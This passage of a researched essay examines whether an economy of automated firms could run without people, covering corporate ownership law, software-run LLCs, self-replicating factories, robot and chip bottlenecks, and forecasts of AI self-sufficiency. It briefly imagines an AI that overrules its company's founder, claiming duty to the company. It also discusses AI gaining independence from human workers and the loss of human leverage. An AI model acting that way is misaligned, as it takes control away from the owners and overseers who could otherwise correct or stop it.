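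Hanson was defending workers who began as human minds, with friendships and some pride in their work, and he expected thoughtless workers to lose out to them. The mining robots in the example of the steel company and the robot company need not have begun that way. Hanson's argument gives no reason to value an economy made up only of such machines, and he didn't claim that it did.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described the extreme case, a technologically advanced society with structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but with no being that is conscious or whose welfare matters morally. It would produce economic miracles with nobody there to benefit, "a Disneyland with no children". In an essay on Slate Star Codex Abridged, Alexander took Bostrom to be worrying that consciousness may not be the most productive way to get work done. If so, competition could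 remove it, just as it removes slow workers.

Korinek's 600 machines may or may not be the kind of society Bostrom compares to an empty park. Korinek's model treats a machine that enjoys its electricity exactly like one that feels nothing, so it can show that an economy without people would function but not whether it would be worth having. If the machines were conscious and their lives went well, it would be wrong to call their economy "utterly pointless", although people might still have good reasons to object to being replaced. Nobody currently has a reliable test for whether machines are conscious or their lives go well. Bostrom's scenario also requires that the last human shareholder has died, sold out or lost the power to collect dividends.

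## Who would own firms that no person runs

Alexander doubted that human shareholders would ever disappear entirely. On Slate Star Codex he argued that people must put up the money for the first company, so even if that company invests in others, which invest in still others, "eventually it all bottoms down in humans". He called people the "stockholders of last resort".

Every chain of owners starts with a person. Years later, though, that person may no longer be acting as an owner, because she may have sold her shares, given them away, died or forgotten that she has them. Company law determines who can then collect the profits and dismiss the managers.

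### What the owner at the end of a chain can do

Suppose a woman owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of an investment company, which owns 60% of Alexander's battery company. If every company pays out its whole profit, she receives 60% of 60% of 60%, or about 22%, of what the battery company earns. Yet she fully controls the battery company, because a majority of the votes is enough to elect a company's directors. She elects the holding company's directors, who use its shares to elect the investment company's directors, who in turn elect the battery company's directors.

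She is the ultimate owner, the person at the end of a chain of shareholdings who can claim the profits and dismiss the managers. She can't order the battery company to pay a dividend or give its chief executive instructions, but she can replace the directors, who decide on dividends. The new directors can pay the dividend or dismiss the chief executive, human or not. They can also begin to wind the company up, and the shareholders then divide whatever is left after it has paid its debts. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, allows only human beings to be directors, so even a Delaware corporation that leaves every decision to software has at least one person who could legally stop it.

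Ordinary listed shares have longer chains of ownership. Quimbee's *Crown EMAK Partners, LLC v. Kurz*, a summary of a 2010 Delaware case, explains that a central body called the Depository Trust Company is the legal owner of many shares. It holds them for banks and brokers, which hold them for the clients who paid for them. Only owners on the company's own list may vote, so a client's vote must pass through two intermediaries. Software could do all of the intermediaries' work without changing who the client is or what she is entitled to.

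Managers can't shut stockholders out for long by not holding elections. If a company goes 13 months without electing directors, the Delaware Code allows any stockholder or director to ask a court to order a meeting, and the election is valid however few voting shares are represented there. A stockholder with one share can therefore force an election, though she would need many more shares to win it.

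An algorithm runs the fund that owns Alexander's battery company, but the fund also has investors. A venture capital fund is usually a partnership that lasts about ten years and then has to return the money. Unless the investors agreed to extend the partnership, the algorithm would have to sell the battery company and pay them.

### Owners who forget, or never check

Commenters on Slate Star Codex suggested several ways a firm could lose its owner without being sold. Roxolan imagined somebody who writes a program to run a steel-mining company, gives it some Bitcoin to start with and then forgets the password for taking money out. Murphy thought a company might legally belong to someone who doesn't know she owns it, isn't competent to stop it or doesn't care.

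A shareholder who forgets her shares still owns them. The company keeps a list of shareholders, and her heirs inherit her place on it. When nobody claims shares for some years, American states take them over and hold them for the owner. In Britain, the property of a person who dies without a will or close family usually goes to the Crown. Shares that nobody claims therefore often end up with a government.

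Nobody, not even a court, can move bitcoin without the password, so Roxolan's company could keep its bitcoin for as long as the program ran. But its mine and robots would be ordinary property, and a court could give them to anyone who proved a claim.

An owner is much more likely to never check on the firm than to forget about it. Deiseach, another commenter, thought that a company's founder might not discover how much power he had given up until he wanted something and the AI disagreed. It could show that its decisions were better for the business and claim that obeying him would breach its duty to the company. She compared him to the founders of family firms whose boards push them out after the company goes public. But those founders usually no longer held most of the votes, and an owner who still does can replace the board however good the AI's argument is.

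Dan Simon replied that owners would keep the means to "pull the plug", because shareholders can lose everything they invested if the company misbehaves. That risk gives a large owner good reason to stay alert, but it protects other people much less, because shareholders normally can't lose more than they invested.

Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) describes a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank that makes this problem look worse. AI-run entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many of them and put very little money in each. If she divides $10 million equally among a thousand entities and one does $5 million of damage, she loses only $10,000, so she has little reason to monitor it. Zucca adds that many entities may run on the same model, so one defect could cause harm in all of them at once. The model's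 developer would then be best placed to prevent the harm, but under current rules it pays only a small fraction of the cost.

Artir, also a commenter, thought competition would remove human owners anyway. He imagined two similar companies, one that pays dividends to people and one that belongs to an AI and reinvests everything. The second would grow faster and drive out the first. But paying dividends doesn't make batteries more expensive to produce, and human shareholders can also leave their profits in the business, as Berkshire Hathaway's did for more than half a century. People who live on their dividends would own a shrinking share of the economy, as Christiano's estimate also implies, but they would lose ground in the same way to people who reinvested everything.

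### When A owns B and B owns A

Murphy's most interesting suggestion was a legal system that allowed company A to own company B while B owned A. Suppose first that people still have a small stake. Each company holds 90% of the other, and people hold the remaining 10% of each. Each business earns $100 a year, and each company pays out everything it receives. If a and b are the companies' total incomes, including the dividends they get from each other, then

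a = 100 + 0.9b, and b = 100 + 0.9a.

The solution is $1,000 for each company. People receive a tenth of that from each of A and B, for a total of $200, which is the entire profit of both companies.

If the companies pay out $200, the human shareholders eventually receive all of it. At first, $20 goes to people and $180 goes back to the companies. When the companies pay out the $180, another $18 goes to people. A tenth of the remaining money goes to people each time, and the payments of $20, $18, $16.20 and so on add up to $200. If the companies pay a dividend just once a year, most of the profit stays inside them for longer, but nobody outside them except the human shareholders has a claim to it.

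Votes don't pass through to outside shareholders as profits do. B's managers cast 90% of the votes at A's meeting, and A's managers cast 90% at B's, so each set of managers keeps the other in office. People own all of both firms but are outvoted nine to one. By contrast, the woman with three 60% stakes received about a fifth of the profit but had full control.

American courts have objected to such arrangements for two centuries. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Speiser v. Baker* (1987) quotes an 1826 New York decision against officers who voted their company's own shares in its elections, "thus securing themselves against the possibility of removal". Under section 160(c) of Delaware's current corporation law, if A holds most of the votes in B, B can't vote its shares in A, and those shares don't count towards the quorum. In the example, the rule applies in both directions, so only the 10%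 of shares held by people can be voted. Holders of just over 5% of the shares could then elect the whole board.

| People's stake in each company | People's share of the profits | People's votes without the rule | People's votes with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 0% | nobody has a claim | none | nobody can vote |

The rule makes no difference in the first two rows, because neither company holds more than half of the other. If people own 60%, the managers still vote the other 40% as a block, and people would have to vote more than two thirds of their own shares against the managers to defeat them. Small shareholders seldom manage that, so they could be worse off with a 60% stake than with a 10% one.

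*Speiser v. Baker* concerned a real case of circular ownership. Health-Chem was listed on the American Stock Exchange. The public held 40% of its shares, Marvin Speiser 10%, Leon Baker 8%, and Health Med, a company with no other substantial asset, the remaining 42%. Health-Chem in turn owned 95% of Health Med, but through a special class of shares that carried only about 9% of the votes. Speiser and Baker held the rest of Health Med's votes, so together they could cast 60% of the votes at Health-Chem while owning less than 35% of it.

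Speiser and Baker quarrelled, and when Speiser sued to force a meeting of Health Med's shareholders, Baker asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to stop Health Med from voting its 42% of Health-Chem. Speiser answered that the rule barred those votes only if Health-Chem held a majority of Health Med's votes, and it held 9%. Chancellor William Allen agreed with him about that clause but refused to dismiss Baker's claim. The rule also covers shares "belonging to the corporation", and Allen thought that shares held by a 95%-owned company could belong to its parent. He added that Speiser might be breaching his duty to the other shareholders by keeping the arrangement going. This reasoning does not depend on whether a person or a program casts the votes.

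A judge may need that freedom, because the literal rule is fairly easy to avoid. Suppose three companies each hold 45% of each of the other two. Each company is then 90% owned by the other two, but neither has a majority in it. The human shareholders are still entitled to all the profit and still lose every vote. California sets the limit at 25%, as *Why A Delaware Corporation Can Not Be A Subsidiary Of A California* explains, so the same arrangement there would take five companies, each holding 22.5% of each of the others. The California rule also doesn't treat a company from another state as a subsidiary, so it may not reach shares that a Delaware company owns in its Californian parent. D.C. Council's *§ 29–305.21. Voting entitlement of shares* has a majority test like Delaware's but allows exceptions in "special circumstances".

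Murphy's full version has no human shareholders. The equations become a = 100 + b and b = 100 + a, which have no solution, because the money circulates between the companies forever and never reaches a person. But the companies can't reach this state by buying out their human shareholders at a fair price. If each business is worth $1,000, the people's shares are worth $2,000, since they carry a claim to everything. If the companies spend $1,000 on half of those shares, the remaining human holders have a claim to all of the remaining $1,000. The last share in human hands is always worth as much as both businesses, so buying it would leave the companies with nothing. If they borrowed the money, the lender would have the claim instead.

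Human owners might well sell their shares for less than a fair price if the managers pay no dividends and win every election, because the shares would then look nearly worthless. Voting rules help to keep human owners in place, because a shareholder who can dismiss the managers has no reason to sell cheaply.

### Owners that nobody owns

Onyomi, a commenter on Slate Star Codex, thought the law already prevented an ascended economy because only humans can own things, and a company is a legal fiction for a group of human owners. John Schilling asked which humans owned the Girl Scouts, Harvard or the Catholic Church. Nobody owns Harvard. Its governing board chooses its own new members, and no member may sell the university or keep its income.

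Businesses can also have owners that belong to nobody. A foundation with no shareholders controls about three quarters of the votes in the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. In 2022 the family that owned the clothing company Patagonia gave all its voting shares to a trust set up to protect the company's purpose. People can therefore lawfully create a chain of ownership that ends with a body nobody owns, so Alexander's "always" was too strong. But the foundation has a board, the trust has trustees, and a public official or a court can intervene if either body ignores its purpose. These people could still stop the company, but they have no profits of their own at stake, so Dan Simon's argument about owners who fear losses doesn't apply to them.

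Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, proposed removing the board and trustees too. His 2014 paper, *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, uses the limited liability company (LLC), a form of business whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules themselves. Someone sets up an LLC, signs an agreement that it will do whatever a certain program decides, and then resigns as its only member. Häusermann's *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems* describes the result as an LLC that owns the program that runs it. The program needs no rights of its own, because the company holds the property and signs the contracts.

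The obvious objection is that a company needs members. The model law that many states have copied dissolves an LLC after 90 days in a row without any. But it doesn't list this among the rules that an LLC's operating agreement can't change, and Bayern's argument relies on that omission. Two LLCs could also be each other's only member. Each would then have the member the law requires, and section 160(c) applies only to corporations. This version of Murphy's circle may be easier to set up.

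Lawyers disagree about whether courts would accept any of this. LoPucki (2021), in *Algorithmic Entities*, agreed that Bayern had shown how anyone could give a program legal personhood, and saw this as a serious danger. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, was unconvinced by critics who expected judges to find a way to stop it because the idea is too strange, because judges fear robots or because law exists to protect humans.

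Chancellor Allen's decision counts against Bayern here, since Allen rejected an arrangement that satisfied the literal words of a clause. But Allen could rule on the votes only because Baker, a shareholder, objected to them in court, and a company without members has nobody in Baker's position. A creditor might sue the company, or a state might cancel it for not paying its annual fees. If it paid its bills on time, it could go on for years before anybody had a reason to ask a judge about it.

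Bayern (2019) also doubted that a rule requiring one human member would change much, asking whether a company with no members really differs from one with thousands who can act only unanimously, and so never act. He pointed out that courts usually judge a company's internal arrangements by the law of the place where it was set up. If one place permits companies with no members, they can probably operate in the others. He thought only a fundamental overhaul of business law could prevent that.

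### Can an AI own property itself?

American lawmakers have mostly tried to stop AI systems from owning things directly. By June 2026, at least nine states had passed or introduced laws denying AI legal personhood, consciousness or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Idaho, North Dakota and Utah had enacted theirs, and Oklahoma's House had approved its bill by 94 votes to 2. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a Kentucky legislator announced a similar bill in September, which would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal charges. These lawmakers seem to worry more that owners will blame their software than that they will lose control of it.

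Denying AI legal personhood doesn't block Bayern's company, because the LLC is the legal person. An Ohio bill, H.B. 469, would come closer to blocking it by forbidding AI systems to own property or hold leadership positions in a business, among other things (Strohacker 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). But the bill might not apply to a company from another state.

Delaware may go the other way. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) described a Delaware proposal to give an AI agent a legal entity that could own property, sign contracts and answer lawsuits under a regulator's supervision. In November, *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* (Cawley, 2026) reported on a state's plan for businesses that an AI could set up and run with only one human. How much that human matters depends on whether she can stop the business, which is Bayern's point about members without power.

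Hadfield and Koh set out the main choice for lawmakers. Lawmakers could require every AI agent that makes a contract to be registered to a person or company that answers for it, although courts rarely hold people liable for acts they couldn't foresee. Or they could let agents sue and be sued in their own names, but each agent would then need assets that a court could seize. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose personhood for AI and recommend control by human beings. A supervised human owner seems the safer choice, mainly because a court can question her and she can switch the software off, while seizing an AI's assets does neither.

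Software can also control money without legally owning it. Xu (2026) accepts in *The Agent Economy* that AI agents can't now own assets, and that a human always holds the bank account or password behind them. He proposes giving agents their own cryptocurrency wallets, so that they could sell services and spend the income on computing and electricity "without human financial intermediation". He calls the result a closed loop, although the money would still come from whoever bought the services.

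Luke the CIA stooge, a commenter on Slate Star Codex, argued that rival companies would race to seize any business without an owner because no property rights would protect it. He was wrong about a company like Bayern's, which could sue a thief just as Harvard could. But he was probably right about a program that has a wallet and no legal entity, because it couldn't go to court. If the program only sold calculations, it might be able to protect itself with good passwords. A steel company would also need a mine, and no land registry will record a program as a mine's owner.

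## What a real economy would need to run without people

A steel company that owns a mine still has to buy tyres, explosives, oil and computer chips. Its suppliers employ people, and so do their suppliers. Alexander said he was nowhere near knowing whether a whole economy could manage without those people. Engineers who hope to build a factory that copies itself have the same problem and have found ways to measure how far they are from solving it.

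### The last 5% of a robot

One measure is material closure, the share of its parts, materials and energy that a production system makes itself. The reproduction condition covers only listed goods, and Alexander lists only steel and robots. A loop could make 50% more steel than it needs and still stop because none of its firms makes ball bearings.

Suppose a mining robot weighs 8 tonnes and a loop of automated firms makes 95% of it by weight. Building 1,000 robots a year takes 8,000 tonnes of parts. The loop makes 7,600 tonnes and has to buy the other 400 from outsiders. To pay for them, it must sell outsiders steel, robots or something else every year, so it isn't a closed loop.

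How much steel the loop must sell depends on the price of the parts. In the earlier example each robot brings in 12 tonnes of steel and its replacement now takes 7.6, leaving 4.4 tonnes to pay for 0.4 tonnes of parts. The loop can therefore pay at most 11 tonnes of steel for a tonne of parts. If it pays 5 tonnes, it grows by 25% a round instead of 50%. Steel costs very roughly $800 a tonne, so the most it can pay is about $9 for a kilogram of parts. That might be enough for bearings, but not for processors. The 12 tonnes are an invented figure, and a real digger moves far more, but the example shows that a percentage by weight can be misleading, because the 5% that the loop has to buy may cost more than everything else in the robot.

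A loop that is short of steel shrinks gradually, but a loop with no chips can't finish a single robot, even though it makes 95% of each one. Stockpiling the parts it can't make would delay the stoppage. A stockpile of 4,000 tonnes would last ten years if the loop built 1,000 robots a year, but less than five if production grew by 50% a year from that level.

A loop might need energy and information from outside as well as parts. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who described a self-copying factory for NASA, wanted closure in all three. A loop that makes every bolt but buys its electricity depends on the power company, and one whose machines stop when a certain engineer can't be reached depends on that engineer. For each kind of part, Freitas and Zachary also asked whether the factory could make it at all, make enough of it, and make it fast enough.

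### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education held a study of automation in space at the University of Santa Clara for about ten weeks. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the proceedings edited by Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), includes one team's design for a factory that would land on the Moon as a 100-ton "seed" and build copies of itself from lunar soil.

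Five paving robots would melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots based on front loaders would dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory and bring in the soil. One section of the factory would extract the useful elements with acid, another would cast and laser-cut parts, and a third would assemble them. A roof of solar cells would supply the power, nominally 1.7 megawatts. After a year of setup, the factory would make its own weight in machinery every year.

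The team chose the one-year doubling time at the start as a trial value. They then estimated how much mass and power each subsystem would need to achieve it, and found that the total mass was consistent with 100 tons. Freitas and Zachary called the numbers crude estimates and the design a proof of principle.

If each factory built only its own copy, there would be 512 factories ten years after landing. The team preferred a faster plan in which all the factories build each new one together. Two factories then need half a year to build the third, three need a third of a year to build the fourth, and so on. After ten years there would be about 12,000 factories, which could produce roughly a million tons a year. After eighteen years they could produce about 4 billion tons a year, roughly the output of world industry at the time. The plan assumes that twice as many machines always finish a job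 in half the time, which is rarely true of construction.

Freitas and Zachary reported that earlier studies of space factories had put closure at 90–96%. This figure is only a rough guide, because those factories were not supposed to copy themselves. The rest were what engineers called "vitamin parts", which are small, light and hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Rockets could bring these from Earth.

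They also calculated closure in chemical elements, based on how much soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of machinery. It would need 2,984 kilograms of soil if it used 84 elements in the same proportions as American industry, but only 45 if its design used 18 elements. In both cases, 2 to 14 kilograms would supply more than 90% of its materials. Almost all the digging was for the last few per cent, so they thought importing those might well be cheaper.

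This calculation doesn't show whether the factory could turn the right elements into a working chip. To prove that, the team would have needed a list of every part in the factory, down to the screws and springs, and of every machine that makes each part. A machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own, which may require further machines. Freitas and Zachary showed that the list ends only if each kind of part requires, on average, fewer than one new kind. For example, if a factory contains 1,000 kinds of part, and making them requires machines with 500 new kinds, which require 250 more, and so on, the list ends at 2,000 kinds.

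The list clearly does end for the world's industry as a whole, since existing machines, with people's help, make all the new ones. It is still unknown how small a part of that industry could manage alone, as it was in 1981, when Freitas and Zachary wrote that "the minimum size of a self-sufficient 'machine economy' remains unknown".

### How fast an automated economy could double

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, avoids the question of minimum size by modelling all of American industry. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he assumes that AI can do any work a person can, and that robots therefore can too. He then calculates how fast the whole system could copy itself if it didn't need workers. His data are US government tables for 2017, which list what each of about 400 industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns.

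His method is von Neumann's, with real data. Let x be the list of every industry's yearly output. For each dollar of output, let A be the table of materials that industries use up, D the table of equipment that wears out, and K the table of equipment they must own. If nobody consumes anything, output has to cover materials, wear and growth at a rate g:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx.

This is easy to solve for a single industry. If producing a dollar of output uses 50 cents of materials and wears out 5 cents of equipment, 45 cents are left for new equipment. If the industry needs 75 cents of equipment for each dollar of yearly output, it can grow at a rate of 0.45 ÷ 0.75, or 0.6 a year, and double in about fourteen months. These figures are invented, but Binder's answer for all 400 industries is close to this.

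The technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, gives his inputs. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees because it can work around the clock. A server with its share of a data centre costs $425,000 and does the mental work of about 130 people. Mines need twice as much equipment as now, because the best ore is mined first. New equipment takes a month to come into use, and new buildings take six months on average.

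| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Factories run as hard as in a national emergency, and people consume nothing | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Factories run day and night, and people consume nothing | 0.95 | 9 months |
| Emergency running, and people consume almost half of the surplus | 0.32 | 2.2 years |
| Day and night running, and people consume two fifths of the surplus | 0.57 | 1.2 years |

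Before allowing for delays and worse ore, Binder finds that making robots and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time to only just over two years, even at today's factory hours. Tables for other rich countries give similar results. He notes that his figure agrees with other estimates that assume full automation, including the one by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought (2025). But this agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because the estimates all share the most important assumption.

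In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, Binder assumes cheaper buildings, shorter-lived equipment, and the cheapest method of making each good from any year since 1947, which cuts the doubling time to between four and eight months. He calls this version "a grab bag of different effects", each uncertain, and it combines methods that no economy has ever used together. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* finds that energy production is the biggest limit on growth with current technology.

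Today's economy makes a lot of consumer goods and few machine tools, so Binder expects total production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again two years later.

The weakest assumption in this argument is that machines can do every job. Binder says that current systems are not close to this and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. But he argues that even if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers.

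That is a good argument about growth if the freed workers can learn the remaining task, which isn't obvious if the task is tuning a chip factory. But it doesn't show whether an economy could run without people. An economy twenty times the size of today's, with every worker doing the one task that machines can't, would still stop if those workers stopped working.

### Robots in 2026

Robots have been helping to make robots for more than forty years. Freitas and Zachary described a plant that the Japanese firm Fujitsu Fanuc was about to open near Lake Yamanaka, where robots would build other robots almost unaided. Fanuc expected it to produce about $70 million of equipment in its first year with 100 supervisors, and $300 million a year five years later with 200 people. This saved a great deal of labour but did not achieve closure, because people elsewhere still mined the metal and made the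 electronics.

In August 2026, Binder wrote that robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. But according to the research organisation Epoch AI, most demonstrations use robots trained on one task in one place, and few show a robot handling new objects or working in a new room. Epoch considers this the main bottleneck. Robots are also typically three to ten times slower than people, which Epoch considers a smaller problem because a robot can work twenty hours a day.

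At that speed and those hours, a robot does between two and seven hours of human work a day. Over a year, that equals the work of between about a third of a full-time worker and slightly more than one, while Binder assumes each robot does the work of four. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimates that a humanoid robot costs about $100,000 and that perhaps 10,000 are made a year. Replacing one worker with these robots would cost between 11 and 37 times what Binder assumes, more than in his tenfold-cost case.

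Prices should fall a great deal, though. Todd assumes that each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, as happened with solar panels. The price would then reach Binder's $30,000 after five or six doublings, when factories were making a little over 400,000 robots a year. That output is plausible, since the car industry makes more than 80 million vehicles a year. One maker, Unitree, already sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, though it is much less capable than a worker.

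Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch, approach the same question through industry, looking at how fast comparable products have spread, how long factories take to build and how many components suppliers can deliver. Like Binder, they assume that robots can already do most manual work, which seems to be the hardest step to forecast.

Even cheap, skilled robots would not be enough if they kept breaking. The journalist Timothy B. Lee made this objection in a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. His example was a robot that had to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wore out. A robot working nonstop at $30 an hour would earn about $5,000 a week, so it would be worth having only if the weekly repair cost less than that. At a third of a person's speed, it would earn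 less than $1,700. Lee pointed out that a human body can work for decades and can heal from injuries such as a cut finger.

Lee had followed a similar case since about 2020, when he visited a university where small wheeled robots from Starship delivered lunches. He wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots are not everywhere. Lee couldn't say exactly why, but suspected a mixture of repairs, human help and thin profits. These robots are far simpler than anything that could maintain a steelworks.

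### The chip supply chain

The hardest parts to make, which NASA's team proposed flying in from Earth, have since become much harder to make. A modern processor goes through more than a thousand manufacturing steps over about three months. Most of the best ones come from Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Each machine has around 100,000 parts, and the mirrors come from the German firm Zeiss. A loop that wanted to make its own chips would have to reproduce this whole chain, including the factories that supply Zeiss.

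Chips also show how misleading weight can be. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* prices an AI server with eight processors at about $275,000. The server weighs about 130 kilograms, so it costs more than $2,000 a kilogram, whereas the loop that makes 95% of its robots could afford $9 a kilogram.

One reader told Binder that chip production was plausibly the main obstacle to doubling an economy's equipment every year. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an economy needs, and that builders can make up for long delays by starting more factories. He conceded that his tables might hide the problem by counting chip production as part of a larger industry. Another reader suggested that older kinds of chip would be much easier to make in quantity.

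Binder's answer addresses the cost of chips but not a shortage of them, and a shortage of an input worth 1% of the total can stop the other 99%. More factories help only if someone can supply the machines to fill them. His tables also make chips look easier to produce than they are. They treat imports as if American industry had made them with American methods, and they assume that buildings take six months on average to become useful. That corresponds to a year of construction, because builders spend the money gradually, but the most advanced chip factories generally take at least two years. These problems could easily delay the first few doublings of an automated economy, though they would not prevent it from growing eventually.

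Lee thought knowledge might be harder to replace than machines. He imagined everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing and leaving the equipment and textbooks behind. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings keep their particular machines from going wrong, and much of that knowledge isn't written down.

Cotra replied that chip companies have a strong reason to train AI on this knowledge, because they can't keep up with demand. She also argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by experiment, as the first engineers did. The first argument seems right about chip factories, where a small improvement is worth a lot of money. It is less convincing for the many obscure suppliers behind them, whose work would cost as much to automate but earn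 much less. For those, Cotra relies on general-purpose robots that can do whatever turns up, which Epoch finds hardly anyone has demonstrated.

### How many people machines still need

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes self-sufficiency as the test for the end of this process. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could survive and keep growing without any people. If a plague killed everyone tomorrow, the AI systems would have to keep the power stations running, repair whatever broke, dig up quartz and turn it into chips. In January 2026 she thought self-sufficiency was plausible within five to ten years.

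Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when it will happen. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years. Lee's middle estimate is fifty years, with less than a 10% chance within twenty and a 10–20% chance that it will never happen. Cotra believes robots are held back mainly by poor brains, which are improving fast. Lee believes their bodies are also inadequate, especially their hands, which lack the touch sensors and fine control of human hands.

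Epoch's findings support Cotra's view of robots' brains, since a robot that can't adapt to a new room has a control problem. But Lee is more convincing about the last few tasks. He expects firms to automate 95–99% of a job with cheap, specialised machines and hire a person for the rest. Someone has to crawl under a floor to connect a cable, and if the ore comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. These jobs are scattered around the world, and for most of them a person is cheaper than a machine good enough to do everything. A company that only wants profit may never automate the last 1%.

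Cotra guesses that the current AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to map the whole chain and track the number over time. Her forecast implies a very steep fall. To go from 30 million people to 1,000 in ten years, the number would have to halve about once every eight months, and the AIs would still need those 1,000 people. A breakthrough could make the fall sudden instead. Cotra also allows that a superintelligent AI might invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and so never need humanoid robots.

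An economy could do without human customers long before it could run without workers. One of Binder's readers asked who would be buying a car every other day if output grew so fast. Another compared the situation to a video game in which the player lands on an alien planet and builds bigger and bigger automated factories, regardless of what the local animals want. Under Kalecki's identity, firms can likewise profit from one another's investment, whether people or machines do the work. Tugan-Baranovsky imagined a colossus of machines with one worker left, but a real one might have ten million. Firms would have to feed and house these workers but could sell almost nothing to anyone else, and the economy would still depend completely on people to run it.

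The trade leverage that Critch and Krueger describe depends heavily on the number of workers. Tens of millions of people in dozens of countries could stop such an economy, although they would find it hard to act together. Cotra worries more about the number falling to a few thousand, because someone could bribe or threaten that many. She suggested that these workers might need no special skills, since an AI could watch through head-mounted cameras and instruct them through earpieces. Lee agreed that this was possible in theory, probably a decade or more before robots could replace the workers, but he hoped that people wouldn't put up with it.

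## What would keep a closed loop going and what would break it

Even if machines could do every job, a closed loop might never start because no firm had a reason to begin it. It might start and then fail to recover from a bad forecast. Or it might run well and still lose to faster-growing rivals, or to a government that taxed it or shut it down.

### The $23 million book

Alexander's only real example of an accidental loop is Peter Lawrence's book on fly genetics, *The Making of a Fly*. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out what had happened and described it in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. In April 2011, when a researcher in his laboratory wanted another copy, Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91, plus $3.99 for shipping.

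Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of another seller, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Together these steps multiplied both prices by about 1.268 a day, so they doubled roughly every three days. From a starting price of $135, bordeebook would have reached its peak of $23,698,655.93 in about 51 days. If bordeebook had multiplied by 1.001 instead, the daily multiplier would have been slightly below one, and both prices would have drifted down.

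Nobody had any reason to buy at these prices when used copies cost $35.54. Eisen suspected that bordeebook didn't own the book. It had a much better reputation than most sellers, so it could list a copy it didn't have and buy one elsewhere once someone ordered it. That would explain why it always charged 27% more. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97. Eisen assumed that somebody had noticed.

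The steel company and the robot company could get into the same kind of spiral if each set its price in dollars by adding a fixed percentage to its costs. A robot takes 8 tonnes of steel to build and brings in 12. If each company adds 30%, every round multiplies prices by 8/12 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 1.13. If each adds 20%, prices fall by 4% a round. They stay level only if each adds about 22.5%, which compounds over the two sales to the 50% profit the loop makes in steel.

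A spiral like this could stop trade, because each company would need more and more cash to buy the same goods. But the robots would still bring in 12 tonnes each, and the companies could go back to swapping steel for robots. The booksellers' programs had no physical production like this behind their prices.

### Would anybody start one?

Some sceptics argue that nobody has a good reason to automate consumption, since the purpose of production is to meet people's wants. People usually call a part of the economy that serves only itself a bubble, and past bubbles have collapsed. On this view, self-serving industries would collapse one at a time, long before they could form an economy that didn't need people.

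This is a good argument about how a loop would begin. Until a group of firms can supply all its own materials and parts, it will stop running if outsiders stop buying from it. Most groups of automated firms that traded mainly with one another would probably fail before reaching that point.

But when a bubble in share prices bursts, what the companies built remains. British railway shares collapsed in the late 1840s, and most of the lines went on carrying passengers and coal. An automated steelworks could likewise outlast its owner's bankruptcy, and a buyer who got it cheaply would find it easier to make a profit. A series of bubbles could therefore build up the equipment that a loop needs. The railways survived because they had customers, though, and a steelworks that nobody could use for years would rust.

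A closed loop only requires owners to postpone consumption. The sceptics are also right that few people would want to automate it. But an owner who can earn 22.5% by buying more robots might put off buying a yacht year after year. Two rival owners who each feared the other's growing power might also build robots for decades, although neither wanted an economy of robots. Meanwhile, their companies would trade like a closed loop, and either owner could end this by spending his money.

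### When the robot company builds too many

Suppose the loop is running and the robot company mistakenly builds too many robots. It has used a reserve of steel to build 120, but at the balanced price of 9.8 tonnes per robot, the steel company's 980 tonnes can buy only 100. Assume that unsold robots don't wear out and that both companies otherwise use everything they have. The outcome depends on how the robot company sets its price.

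| Robot company's response | Price in tonnes per robot | Unsold robots |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the price until every robot sells | 8.2, then 11.8, then 8.2, and so on | None |
| Keeps the price and stores the surplus | 9.8 throughout | 20 in every period |
| Cuts the price half as far and stores the rest | 9.0, then 9.8 | 11, then none |
| Raises the price to recover its costs | 11.8, then 18.7 | 37, then all of them |

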